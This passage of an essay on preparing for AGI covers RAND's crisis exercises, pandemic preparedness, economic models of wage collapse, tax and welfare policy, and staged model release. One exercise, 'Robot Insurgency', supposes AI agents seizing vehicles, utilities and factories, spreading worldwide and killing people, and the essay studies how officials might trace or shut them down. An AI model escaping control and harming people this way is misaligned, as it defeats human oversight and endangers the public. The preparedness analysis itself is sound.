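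Exercises are good at exposing missing authority and conflicting plans because players can challenge each other's decisions. Someone writing a scenario alone controls every official in it, so he can write that the president orders every infected robot in the country shut down and the robots stop. In an exercise, another player may object that no law allows the order, or that another department needs the robots running.

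Acting out a role may also help people predict what others will do. In 2002 the forecasting researcher Kesten Green tested how well people could predict the outcomes of six real conflicts. People using their own judgement were right 28% of the time and game theorists 37%, while groups who acted out the conflicts reached the real outcome 64% of the time. Those conflicts had a few identifiable parties with fairly clear aims, which may not be true of the arrival of AGI.

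### Early games about AI

AI researchers were already using role play when AGI still seemed distant. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, included a role-play session in a 2019 workshop. Cussins's *Strategy Workshop Summary* reports that even players in seemingly powerful positions felt they had too few tools. Poor coordination, sometimes within a single group, made it harder to act decisively. Players felt more able to influence events once they had set up channels for monitoring and communication.

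By then, Shahar Avin and colleagues had run 30 sessions of their own game, which they describe in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019). They wanted to identify the most important decisions and the gaps in existing research, and to teach players about both. Their work led to *Intelligence Rising*, in which teams run competing AI companies and governments over several imagined years, and one team's research or treaty changes what the others can do next.

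By 2024 the facilitators had run 43 games of *Intelligence Rising*. Players often reached international agreements, then had trouble keeping them. The facilitators came to think that AI could destabilise societies well before it becomes radically transformative, and that a few actors hold most of the power to steer it, partly because AI needs so much computing power. But the games are weak evidence on that last point, because their designers decide in advance how much an advantage in computing helps a player. They are better evidence of how people behave once they believe they are in a race.

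### Two hours in the Situation Room

RAND's games are shorter and concentrate on a single crisis. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain that American policy on AGI will probably develop in response to crises, because AGI's effects are too uncertain for lawmakers to deal with most of them in advance. RAND therefore wants to learn what officials would wish they had prepared.

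Each game lasts two hours and needs 10 to 16 players, who don't have to prepare. They usually play members of the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. A specialist briefs them on the opening situation and answers their questions. They discuss their goals and options while notetakers record what they say, especially which tools and plans they wish they had. In the second turn, the players get a new briefing, usually with worse news. At the end, the facilitator asks them to judge their first response, and some groups also work backwards to identify what someone could have done before the crisis.

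The events are set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present. In *Robot Insurgency*, a cyberattack takes over self-driving cars, drones, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who launched it. A week later in the game, investigators establish that AI agents are acting on their own. The agents have spread around the world and started taking over factories, and their goals are unknown.

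Smith and colleagues ran this game four times, and each time the players' plans depended on who they thought was responsible. If China had attacked, they considered it an act of war and wanted to move forces to deter an invasion of Taiwan. If an AI was acting alone, they needed China's help to close down networks before it spread further. The United States could hardly do both at once, so players asked for a faster way to trace such attacks and looked for steps that would help no matter who was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have reached.

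All four groups also wanted to shut down the machines most at risk, but doubted the government could do it. Private companies own most of these machines, and many come from abroad. Players did not know which infrastructure to disconnect first, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Some thought off switches would work only if manufacturers built them into each machine's hardware, since an attacker could disable a software switch. Others worried about how such switches would affect security and civil rights.

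Repeating the game with different people uncovered problems that a single group could easily have missed. In the second turn, every group proposed coordinating with companies and foreign governments, but only one pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and internet networks they would use. If each group has a one-in-four chance of noticing a flaw like this, the chance that at least one group notices it is 68% with four groups (1 − 0.75⁴) and 94% with ten.

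RAND built the games to be easy to repeat. Girven, who works on them at RAND, says his team ran 52 games across nine scenarios in the first year. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports a total in the hundreds.

| Scenario | Games in RAND's report | The crisis | Something players wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months; then an American company says it has AGI and asks for government support | A quick way to check technical claims |
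| Robot Insurgency | 4 | A cyberattack of unknown origin turns out to be the work of uncontrolled AI agents | A quick way to trace an attack |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | An AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several groups race to get similar weapons | Earlier warning of outbreaks |

The lack of an agreed definition of AGI became a practical problem in the *Two Moonshots* exercise. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players' views on how much time the government had to respond depended on what they took AGI to be. Those who thought the first country to reach it would gain a lasting advantage wanted to bypass normal government procedures. Players also disagreed about which danger was worse. Those most afraid of falling behind China wanted to speed up American development or hinder China's, while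 those most afraid of the technology itself would have given up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. A briefing could clear up some of the technical confusion, but officials in a real crisis would still disagree about which danger to put first.

In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) found that the 119 players in the Viral Uplift exercise disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. The players' highest priority was better surveillance for new diseases, which would also help against a natural outbreak. A government could therefore pay for it without first resolving the disagreement about AI.

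### Rehearsing an economic crisis

Unlike a cyberattack, which gives one committee an obvious emergency, mass unemployment can build up over months, and no single official is responsible for all of it. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) covers 26 games that RAND ran between April 2025 and May 2026 about this slower kind of disruption. People from government, business and civil society played one of two scenarios, *Economic Crisis* or *Business and Civil Society*. RAND wanted to know which capabilities and ready-made plans they would need if the economy could become unstable, people could stop accepting the authority of their institutions, and technical control of AI could fail.

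In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could replace whole categories of workers faster than existing safety nets could handle. The four researchers' main conclusion is that the disruption could outpace every tool the government now has. The agreement is impressive because the players worked in such different fields. The scenarios already assumed that advanced AI would cause severe economic disruption, so the games cannot show how many jobs would go or how fast. But given that premise, experienced people could not think of an existing programme they trusted to work in time.

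Some of the preparation can happen outside government. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) combines observations from five RAND exercises with interviews and earlier research. It recommends that even small firms put a named executive in charge of AI, list where they use it, and make sure a person can override it in important decisions. Large customers and insurers could demand evidence of safety before they sign contracts. Employers, unions and charities could plan for people to move into other work. Cibralic and colleagues say existing law allows all of these steps, which avoids the lack of authority that held up players in other games. But the steps still depend on firms being willing to spend money before a crisis.

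### What pandemic exercises changed

AGI has not yet tested any of these lessons, but COVID-19 arrived soon after two large pandemic exercises. In October 2016, more than 950 people from the British government, the health service and local emergency groups took part in Exercise Cygnus. Over three days, they responded to an imaginary flu pandemic in its seventh week, with up to half the population likely to fall ill. The organisers concluded that Britain's plans and resources could not cope with a severe pandemic. Each organisation had its own plan, but nobody had an overview of how the plans fitted together. Participants also doubted that social care could look after all the patients hospitals would need to discharge.

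The exercise led to some preparation. Ministers set up a board to act on its 22 lessons, and officials drafted emergency legislation that became the basis of the Coronavirus Act 2020. But the government paused much of the other work to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. By June 2020 it had finished work on only eight of the 22 lessons. That spring, English hospitals discharged about 25,000 people into care homes in a month, many without a COVID-19 test.

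Cygnus also shared a mistaken assumption with the plans it tested. Heather Hallett, who chairs Britain's Covid-19 inquiry, concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. British planners had concentrated on flu and expected to manage its effects, not to stop it spreading. They therefore had no system ready for testing and tracing millions of people, and a flu exercise was unlikely to make them notice the gap.

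The American exercise, Crimson Contagion, ran from January to August 2019. The Department of Health and Human Services imagined a flu virus that tourists bring home from China and that kills 586,000 Americans. Federal agencies and 12 states took part. A draft report from that October, which *The New York Times* published the following March, described confusion over which federal agency was in charge. States did not know how to request equipment, and the country could not quickly make enough masks.

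The first known American COVID-19 case came about three months after the draft. That was too little time to build a mask industry, but the government could have agreed on who was in charge. In March 2020, with the virus already spreading, the White House transferred leadership of the response from the health department to the Federal Emergency Management Agency.

A much smaller exercise in South Korea had a more direct effect. Reuters reported that in December 2019 about two dozen infectious-disease specialists worked through an imaginary case in which a family returns from China with an unexplained pneumonia. They developed a method of testing for an unknown coronavirus and used it when the real one arrived weeks later. They were lucky in their choice of disease, but they could also put what they learned into practice themselves. Acting on the lessons of Cygnus required money and decisions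 from people across the government, and someone had to keep asking for them for years.

### Preparedness scores and what happened in 2020

Exercises test part of a country's preparation, while a score is meant to measure all of it. In October 2019 researchers in the United States and Britain published the Global Health Security Index, which gave each of 195 countries a score out of 100 for preparations such as laboratories, disease surveillance and emergency plans.

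| Country | Rank in 2019 | Score | Reported COVID-19 deaths per million people by the end of 2020 (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 83.5 | 1,050 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 77.9 | 1,100 |
| New Zealand | 35 | 54.0 | 5 |
| Vietnam | 50 | 49.1 | 0.4 |

Comparing these four countries makes the index look worse than useless, which isn't entirely fair, because rich countries tend to score well and also have older populations and count their dead more completely. Suppose, with invented figures, that the virus kills 5% of infected people over 65 and 0.1% of everyone else. If infections spread evenly, a country where a fifth of people are over 65 loses about 1.1% of those infected, and one where a twentieth are over 65 loses about 0.35%. The older country's death rate is about three times as high even if both respond equally well.

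Researchers who adjusted for such differences reached conflicting results. Thomas Bollyky and colleagues compared 177 countries in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (2022) and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infection or fatality rates. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections. Jorge Ledesma and colleagues (2023) used age-adjusted estimates of all the extra deaths in each country, including those that governments had missed, and found that countries with higher scores had fewer deaths.

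The index may therefore have measured something useful, but it gave little warning that its two top-ranked countries would do so badly. It recorded whether a country had laboratories and plans, but could not show whether leaders would use them quickly or people would follow advice. Anyone who scores countries on their readiness for AGI will have the same problem.

### Who plays and who writes the script

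The players in a RAND game are often not the people who would respond to a real crisis. Smith and colleagues list 50 players across the four *Robot Insurgency* games. Only 17 were current or former government officials, and 11 of those were in the same game. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations, and in one game nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. RAND also sought players who already worked on AI or had shown an interest in it. A real committee would probably include people who had never thought about a rogue AI, and they might need most of the two hours to accept that it was possible.

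Designers influence an exercise's result by fixing some events and rules in advance. RAND writes the second turn before play begins, so the AI agents spread around the world whatever the players did in the first. This makes the four games easy to compare, but players never find out whether their first decision would have worked. *Intelligence Rising* gives players more influence over later events, though the designers' rules still determine what each action achieves.

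The choice of crisis can also serve the people who organise the exercise. In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reported in October that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what would happen after an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely catastrophe was a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet or even water, and many people in the industry expected a major event within six to 12 months. OpenAI confirmed that it holds preparedness exercises but said it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. According to Curi, the planning consists mainly of educating members of Congress. The executives know that regulation cannot pass now, and they want to influence the laws that politicians turn to after a disaster. Such preparation may protect the companies more than the public.

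Sean Lawson, who writes critically about cybersecurity policy, thinks these companies are repeating a script that has failed for thirty years. In *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026), he describes people who treat a cyber catastrophe as certain, assume that the public will panic, and expect Washington to act only afterwards, unless the scenario frightens officials into acting sooner. Journalists then treat important people's worry as evidence of the danger. Two of the *Robot Insurgency* groups did spend part of their first turn discussing how to prevent panic. Lawson is right that rehearsing an attack does not make it more likely. But officials can check whether the American government is able to find and switch off a particular kind of robot, however unlikely the attack is.

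These exercises have no control group. Britain faced COVID-19 only once, after Cygnus, so nobody knows how it would have done without the exercise. Researchers could at least test whether a new capability changes what players decide. Smith and colleagues plan to rerun *Robot Insurgency* with additions such as a fast way to trace the attack, or with a written response plan for players to criticise. If they gave the tracing tool to 10 of 20 groups at random, they could see whether it stopped players from preparing for war with the wrong enemy. At two hours a game, that would take 40 hours of play, less than RAND's team ran in its first year.

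## Economic models of the transition and the policies they support

The players in RAND's economic games had to assume severe disruption. Economists use models to try to work out under what conditions it would happen. These models are sets of equations for calculating wages, output and growth from assumptions about technology. They can't yet be tested against an economy that has AGI. But two people who disagree about whether wages will collapse can use a model to find the assumption they disagree on, and a government can look for policies that work under either assumption.

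### Tasks, machines and wages

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, break all human work into small tasks that never change. An economics lecturer, for example, recalls theories, puts them in order, prepares slides and reads students' faces. Even a new job such as writing prompts for chatbots only recombines old tasks. Korinek and Suh suggest measuring a task's complexity by how much computing a machine needs to do it. Walking on two legs over rough ground is easy for people, but it takes a machine far more computing than adding up a spreadsheet.

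Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and only people can do the rest. This level rises exponentially, as computing power has. A finished product needs all the tasks, and plenty of one does little to make up for a shortage of another. At first, workers gain from automation because machines produce more of everything else, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. But automation also crowds workers into fewer tasks, which makes their labour less scarce, and eventually this outweighs the gain.

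Suppose an economy has nine units of capital (its machines, buildings and computers) and one unit of labour. Machines can do a share F of the tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Korinek and Suh's equations then reduce to

output Y = 1 ÷ (F²/9 + (1 − F)²)

wage = Y² × (1 − F)²

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Income from capital | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
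| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.60 | 3.24 | 0.36 | 90% |
| 70% | 6.92 | 4.31 | 2.61 | 62% |
| 80% | 9.00 | 3.24 | 5.76 | 36% |
| 90% | 10.00 | 1.00 | 9.00 | 10% |

The wage more than quadruples by the time machines can do 70% of the tasks. The next 20 percentage points of automation eliminate the entire gain, even though output keeps rising. Workers earn 3.24 both at 50%, when the wage is still rising, and at 80%, when it is falling. Decades of rising wages are therefore no evidence that the later stages of automation are safe.

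Once machines can do 90% of the tasks, labour is no longer scarce. From then on, people and machines compete for the same tasks, and an extra worker adds only as much as an extra unit of capital. Korinek and Suh call this a wage collapse. It can be sudden, as in another of their examples, which has slightly more capital and tasks that are even harder to substitute for one another. Wages there climb until machines can do about 80% of the tasks, and soon afterwards fall by about 85%.

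Everyone in the model who wants a job has one, so all the damage takes the form of lower pay. In a real economy, some of it would be unemployment, because employers rarely cut wages and the law often sets a minimum. The model also has a single household that owns all the capital and ends up ten times richer, since it collects the 9.00 from capital as well as the wage of 1.00. A wage collapse is a disaster mainly for people who own no capital, and real ownership is far less even than in the model. The richest tenth of American households hold about two-thirds of the country's wealth.

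### How fast is too fast

The table keeps capital fixed at nine units, but automation makes capital more profitable, so people invest more. If capital had quadrupled to 36 units by the time machines could do 90% of the tasks, the wage would be about 9.5 instead of 1. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps pace with automation. In this model, a steady labour share, such as the United States had for a century, would mean that investment had kept up, not that automation is harmless.

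Human tasks might have a maximum complexity, because a brain can do only so much computing. If so, the race ends when the frontier passes that maximum, and the wage in this example falls to 1 however much capital there is. If there are always some harder tasks that only people can do, the outcome depends on how quickly machines take over the others. Korinek and Suh derive formulas for this case, which give the following results with the values they use in their simulations.

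| Yearly shrinkage in the share of tasks only people can do | Wages in the long run |
|---|---|
| 1% | Grow 2% a year |
| 5% | Grow 10% a year |
| 9% | Grow 18% a year, the maximum |
| 12% | Grow 12% a year |
| 15% | Grow 6% a year |
| More than 18% | Fall to the return on capital and stay there |

These growth rates depend on the values chosen, so they are not predictions. The more informative pattern is that faster automation is better for workers up to a point, so a policy of resisting it from the start would keep wages low.

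Korinek and Suh also simulate four scenarios that start with machines able to do about 61% of tasks. In "business as usual", the remaining share shrinks by 1% a year and wages keep rising. The two AGI scenarios use AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 estimate that AGI was five to 20 years away. Wages collapse before full automation in both, and after only about three years in the faster one. In the fourth scenario, AI quickly takes over a large block of tasks but leaves a long tail of harder ones. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, when enough new capital has built up to make labour scarce again. Workers need several years of support in this scenario and permanent support in the AGI scenarios. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) uses the same four scenarios to argue that policy has to adapt as events unfold.

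Small changes to the assumptions can reverse the results. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages eventually collapse even under business as usual. In one simulation, they peak after about ten years. If AI also automates research, technology can improve so quickly that wages rise again after the collapse. Korinek and Suh think both forces are plausible but did not combine them in one model, so they cannot say which would affect wages more.

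They also consider limiting automation. Society might reserve some jobs for people even when machines could do them, with judges and priests as the usual examples, or a government could slow automation directly. In the 20-year AGI scenario, a government that cared only about wages would let automation run freely for 14 years and then hold it back. Wages would keep growing exponentially, but the economy would eventually give up almost all the output it could have had. Letting automation continue and sharing out the income from capital would sacrifice far less output, provided that the owners of capital can be made to share it.

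### Letting investment drive the technology

Korinek and Suh's frontier rises at the same rate regardless of spending. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, drops this simplification in *GATE* (2025), which describes a model that anyone can run online. Spending on chips, data centres and research adds to a stock of *effective compute*, or computing power adjusted for better algorithms. More effective compute means that AI can do a larger share of human tasks and companies can run more copies of it on the tasks it already does. Output rises, and part of the increase goes back into AI. This cycle can keep speeding up growth until something slows it, such as an energy shortage, the expense of building factories quickly or the tasks that AI still cannot do.

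Users choose the inputs, including how much AI and human work depend on each other, the returns to research spending, the cost of building quickly, and the limit on hardware efficiency. They also set how much computing it would take to automate everything, which nobody knows. For each set of choices, the program calculates output, consumption, investment and automation over time, and how computing is split between training new systems and running existing ones.

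Epoch AI's model has an optional setting that makes investors unsure how much computing power full automation would take and lets them learn as results come in. Epoch AI expects this uncertainty to make them invest more cautiously. In the model, displaced workers either move smoothly into the remaining tasks or leave the workforce permanently. Real workers would fall somewhere between these extremes, where policies such as retraining are supposed to help.

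Epoch AI lists many other omissions. The model ignores the supply of training data, treats all algorithmic progress as a single number and does not allow new tasks to appear. It does not distinguish manual from mental work, and it leaves out productivity gains unrelated to AI. A benevolent planner makes every investment decision on behalf of one typical household, a simplification the researchers chose to avoid arbitrary guesses about how AI companies would compete. As a result, *GATE* can help explore how large an economy might become and how soon, but not how the money would be distributed.

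### Whether companies would automate too much

In Korinek and Suh's basic model, markets work perfectly, so companies automate as much as is best for the economy. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) concludes that companies automate too much, because it treats workers as customers too. A company that replaces a worker keeps all the savings but loses only a small part of what that worker used to spend.

Suppose that replacing one worker saves a company $30,000 a year. The worker then spends less, which reduces the profits of 20 similar companies, including this one, by $2,000 each. The company that automated gains $28,000, but the 20 companies together save $30,000 and lose $40,000. Each company has the same incentive to automate, and if they all do, both their owners and their workers end up poorer.

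The paper compares ways to correct this. In the example, a tax of $38,000 for each replaced worker would make the company pay for the losses it causes to others, so it would automate only if it saved more than $40,000. In the paper's model, only this tax fixes the problem completely. A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would help the worker, but the company would still gain $28,000 from the replacement. With a 25% tax on profits, it would gain $21,000 and still have good reason to automate. Retraining workers and giving them shares in their companies would partly help, because displaced workers would have more to spend.

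The result depends on the lost spending not being replaced. If the owners spend or invest what they save, other companies gain customers, and the tax could block useful automation. Officials would also need to know which layoffs AI caused, and counting layoffs would miss jobs that companies eliminate by not replacing workers who retire. The paper acknowledges that a full analysis would have to weigh administrative burdens and political feasibility.

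Still, the comparison separates two aims of taxation that politicians often confuse, raising money for people who lose work and changing how much work companies automate. A basic income funded by a profits tax doesn't change how much companies automate, however generous it is.

### Choosing a policy before knowing the scenario

Governments must choose policies before they know which economic model is right. Dynan and Elmendorf (2026) studied how AI could affect the US federal budget under different combinations of faster growth, greater inequality, job losses and a larger share of income going to capital. They concluded that policies that work in several scenarios would be especially valuable. Anthropic instead sorts nine categories of policy ideas by how severe the disruption would have to be to justify them, starting with measures it considers suitable in nearly every scenario.

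Google DeepMind has published two policy evaluations titled *Economic Policy for AGI*. In one, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, Jacobs and Imas (2026) evaluate eleven policies on four criteria: whether a policy gives people agency and democratic power, whether it protects their welfare, whether a government could carry it out, and whether it would last across different scenarios. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reports that the institute publishes essays by researchers inside and outside the company, and that these "should not be read as Google's official view".

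These criteria can conflict. A monthly payment from the state could protect people's welfare while making them depend on whoever controls the budget, which is the danger Kulveit and colleagues saw in oil states. Shares or a seat on a company's board would give people more power but might not cover their living costs. There is no formula for how much welfare is worth a given loss of power, so any overall ranking reflects a political choice about how to weigh the two.

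The accompanying research paper, *Economic Policy for AGI*, assesses 24 labour, welfare and tax policies. Its scenarios range from mild disruption to an economy with hardly any human work. It recommends a phased, "least regret" strategy based on a negative income tax, combined with support for particular industries. A *least-regret policy* is one that does acceptably well in every scenario considered. The invented scores below show how such a policy can be preferable to policies that do better in a particular scenario.

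| Policy | Mild disruption | Many jobs lost | Almost no paid work | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining only | 8 | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| Negative income tax | 7 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Large basic income, paid for by taxing capital | 2 | 5 | 9 | 6 |

*Regret* is the gap between a policy's score and the best score in the same scenario. Retraining scores highest when disruption is mild, but when almost no paid work remains, it scores 0 and the basic income scores 9. The negative income tax has a regret of at most three points in any scenario.

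This way of choosing ignores how likely each scenario is. Someone who assigns a probability of 90% to mild disruption, 8% to many lost jobs and 2% to the end of paid work should expect an average score of about 7.5 from retraining and 7.0 from the negative income tax. Much of the disagreement about preparing for AGI is therefore about whether a small chance of an extreme outcome should affect policy now. Whoever selects the scenarios also influences the answer, because adding a catastrophe to the list makes a cheap, modest policy look worse.

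### Can AI agents judge economic policy?

The DeepMind paper evaluates its 24 policies with an automated multi-agent method. Automation makes it practical to examine every policy in every scenario and to repeat the exercise when the assumptions change. A human panel would take much longer and might tire or defer to its most senior member.

Agents that share an underlying model, or that learned from the same texts, are likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose 80% of the variance in their errors is common to all of them. Averaging the estimates of 100 agents would then reduce the typical error by only about 10%, compared with 90% if their errors were independent. Their agreement could look like a broad consensus while providing little more evidence than a single agent's opinion.

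No one has yet seen how these policies perform after AGI. AI agents learn about basic income and wage subsidies from economists' writing, which is based on economies where most adults could find work. An automated score is more useful for finding policies that deserve closer study than for choosing between two with similar scores. Researchers could test such a method by using it to rank past policies whose results are known, without giving the agents access to those results.

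### Why a negative income tax?

A *negative income tax* uses a single formula to pay people whose income is below a certain level and tax those above it. With a guarantee of $12,000 a year and a rate of 40%, someone with no income receives $12,000. Someone earning $20,000 receives $4,000, because the payment shrinks by 40 cents for each dollar earned. The payment reaches zero at $30,000, and someone earning $50,000 pays $8,000 in tax.

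The main argument for starting with this policy is that it responds to events without a new law. If AI reduces a translator's earnings from $50,000 to $10,000, she goes from paying $8,000 to receiving $8,000. Nobody has to prove that AI caused the loss. If the disruption never comes, it still helps people on low pay, and it costs less than sending a full basic income to everyone.

The law would still have to change if disruption became severe. Suppose that among 100 adults, some earn $50,000 each and the rest earn nothing. When 40 are out of work, the scheme breaks even, because the other 60 pay in $480,000 and the 40 receive the same amount. That leaves nothing for schools or hospitals, and if more people lose their jobs, the scheme runs a deficit. A negative income tax is therefore a reasonable base for mild and moderate scenarios, but if there were little paid work, the government would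 have to find the money for it elsewhere.

A negative income tax that takes back 40 cents of every extra dollar earned gives people less reason to work, and American experiments between 1968 and 1982 found that recipients did work somewhat less. This matters less as AI takes over more work, because the economy then loses less when a person stays at home. Payments can also be slow to arrive. If the tax office learns a person's income only once a year, someone who loses a job in February could wait more than a year for help. A government that wants this option would first have to build a payment system that updates every month.

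### Who pays when wages shrink

Income and payroll taxes raised more than four-fifths of American federal revenue in 2024, and most of that came from pay. Korinek and Lockwood (2025), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, consider what could replace this revenue. In the first stage, AI displaces workers but people still do most of the consuming, so a government could rely mainly on consumption taxes. It could also tax some goods more heavily than others, which economists usually discourage. Later, as autonomous AGI systems come to dominate the economy, people's consumption could become too small a share of it to be the main source of revenue.

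OpenAI also wants governments to depend less on taxing work. Its paper "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age" proposed higher taxes on corporate profits and capital gains, along with a tax on automated labour, according to City AM's *OpenAI calls for ‘tax on automated labour’*. By the reasoning of *The AI Layoff Trap*, the tax on automated labour could slow the replacement of workers, while the taxes on profits would only raise money. The more the automated labour tax slows that replacement, the less it collects, so a government should not plan to fund a basic income with it.

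Trammell and Ho sort the main proposals for what a government could give people into a few types, including regular cash payments, free services such as housing or health care, personal stakes in capital, and a state investment fund. A family with its own shares keeps its income when a new government cuts the budget, but it can also sell the shares and spend the money. A state fund avoids that risk but leaves the capital under political control. A negative income tax is easier to start with because it needs no stock of assets. But if wages collapse, Korinek and Suh's model suggests that owning capital will matter more than earning wages, and it is easier to spread ownership before the capital becomes enormously valuable.

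### Amodei's steps

Amodei arranges his proposals by how badly the job market is doing. He starts with measurement, because governments have data that AI companies lack. If jobs begin to disappear, he wants to slow the losses with training grants, better job matching, tax incentives for companies that keep their staff, and *wage insurance*, which pays part of the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job. If demand for human work falls permanently, he proposes long-term income support, perhaps a basic income funded by taxes on relevant companies or capital gains.

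A retention incentive resembles an automation tax in reverse. In the earlier example, paying the company $38,000 to keep its worker would influence its decision as much as charging it $38,000 for replacing the worker. But the government would spend the money instead of collecting it, and would also pay companies that had never planned to replace anyone. Amodei accepts such inefficiencies because he expects productivity gains from AI to offset them.

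Wage insurance has a better record than many programmes for displaced workers. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* calls the evidence for it promising. An American programme for workers over 50 who lost jobs to foreign competition paid half the difference between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years. Someone who went from $45,000 to $35,000 could receive $5,000 a year, which made it easier to accept the new job quickly. But wage insurance only supplements pay from a new job, so it fails in scenarios where there are no new jobs.

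Amodei argues that money is the less important part of the problem, and that people will also need purpose and agency. He thinks policy cannot supply these directly but can buy time for society to work them out. This is a more modest claim than promising a basic income as the answer. However, a plan to buy time needs to estimate how much time is required. With the job losses in the five-year AGI scenario, two years of wage insurance would run out before many recipients had found a lasting occupation.

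Both he and OpenAI sell the technology that would displace workers, so they have reasons to present the damage as manageable with taxes and transfers. They would also pay some of the taxes they propose, which makes their offers more credible than a request for public money alone. How serious the offers are will depend on the details. For example, a tax on what OpenAI calls "sustained AI-driven returns" would collect nothing from a company for as many years as it reports losses.

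### Is it too early for these plans?

In July 2026, more than 200 economists and prominent figures in AI called for action on AI's social and economic effects, according to *AI's Economic Reckoning* (Guggenheim, 2026). Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who has long doubted the larger claims about AI and productivity, told Guggenheim that AI was likely to displace 10% of jobs within a decade.

That forecast can support either side. The United States has about 160 million jobs, so losing 10% of them over ten years means losing 1.6 million a year, roughly the number of people American employers lay off in an ordinary month. Existing programmes could probably cope with that if the losses were spread evenly. But AI Frontiers cites research suggesting that up to 90% of job losses from automation occur in the first year of recessions, when companies are looking for savings anyway. In the worst case,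 more than 14 million of the 16 million jobs could disappear in one year, compared with fewer than nine million lost in the recession of 2008 and 2009. Even a sceptic's forecast therefore gives governments a reason to prepare emergency income support before the next recession.

Others doubt that AI will spread quickly enough to justify the larger plans. Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* reports objections from Seb Krier of Google DeepMind to a plan that projects 50% economic growth in 2032. He is sceptical that AI will spread so fast and that a government could fund a much larger welfare state from data centres alone. He also considers several years of central control over computing and research too heavy-handed, because it leaves little room for experiments.

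His objection about funding is especially strong against spending commitments that begin immediately. A government that promised generous payments because it expected 50% growth, and then got 2%, would have to borrow or break its promise. The objection is weaker against a law that sets out a benefit now but expands it only when employment or labour's share of income falls below a stated level. Such a law costs little if growth stays normal, but it is hard to choose a measure that would reveal the trouble early enough.

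### Which path the data favour

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, argue that the important unit to study is a group of AI agents working together inside a company, whereas most benchmarks test agents one at a time. Companies normally stop growing when organising more people becomes too costly. Agents that coordinate well enough could remove that limit, and the economy would look very different. In a note announcing the essay, Imas calls the wider economy "almost remarkably unchanged" so far and expects AI to affect wages before employment.

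Some of the best-known early evidence points the other way. In the first version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, from August 2025, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records covering millions of American workers. They found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations did not fall similarly, and pay changed much less than employment did. If companies adapt by hiring fewer beginners, a government that tracks only wages will notice the change too late.

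A Danish study from the same year found almost no effect on pay or hours. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. Two years after ChatGPT appeared, they could rule out an average effect larger than 1% on either measure. This average could hide losses among young workers, and Danish employers may have been slower to change than American ones. Both studies also predate the much stronger AI agents of 2026.

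None of this looks like Korinek and Suh's fastest scenario. If its five-year period had started in May 2023, when Hinton made his estimate, wages across the economy would have collapsed by about mid-2026, amid very rapid growth. That did not happen. But the period could have started later, since AI's ability to do a task in a test does not mean that companies are using it.

The evidence does not distinguish business as usual from the 20-year AGI scenario, or from a burst of automation that has only begun to affect beginners. Wages can rise at first in all three. The share of tasks that only people can do would distinguish them sooner. In the simulations, this share starts at about 39% and after five years falls to about 37% under business as usual, and to about 29% on the way to AGI in 20 years. Statistical agencies do not publish this figure, and job titles are a poor substitute, because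 an accountant can keep her title while AI takes over half her tasks. Amodei points out that Anthropic has an index of how people use its model, Claude. A government could combine such records from several AI companies with its own data on pay and hiring, and run the same survey of tasks every year.

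## Releasing systems in stages

Release is the part of the transition that developers control directly, since they decide who can use a new model, when, and with which safeguards. In a *staged release*, a developer gives a system to larger and larger groups, or releases stronger and stronger systems, and leaves time to learn between stages.

### OpenAI's case for gradual release

Sam Altman made the best-known argument for this approach in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), which OpenAI published three months after ChatGPT appeared. He argued that a gradual transition to AGI is better than a sudden one because people and institutions need time to see what the systems do, experience their benefits and harms, and write rules. A gradual transition would also let AI and society develop together, and let people work out what they want from AI, "while the stakes are relatively low". Because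 most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, OpenAI expected to learn more by releasing weaker systems and correcting them than by planning without that experience.

The argument for staged release works only if lessons from weak systems apply to strong ones. A developer can learn something about its next chatbot from one that invents facts, but very little about a model that can break into a power station. OpenAI partly allowed for this by writing that it would significantly change its plans if releases began to help malicious actors, disrupt society or accelerate an unsafe race.

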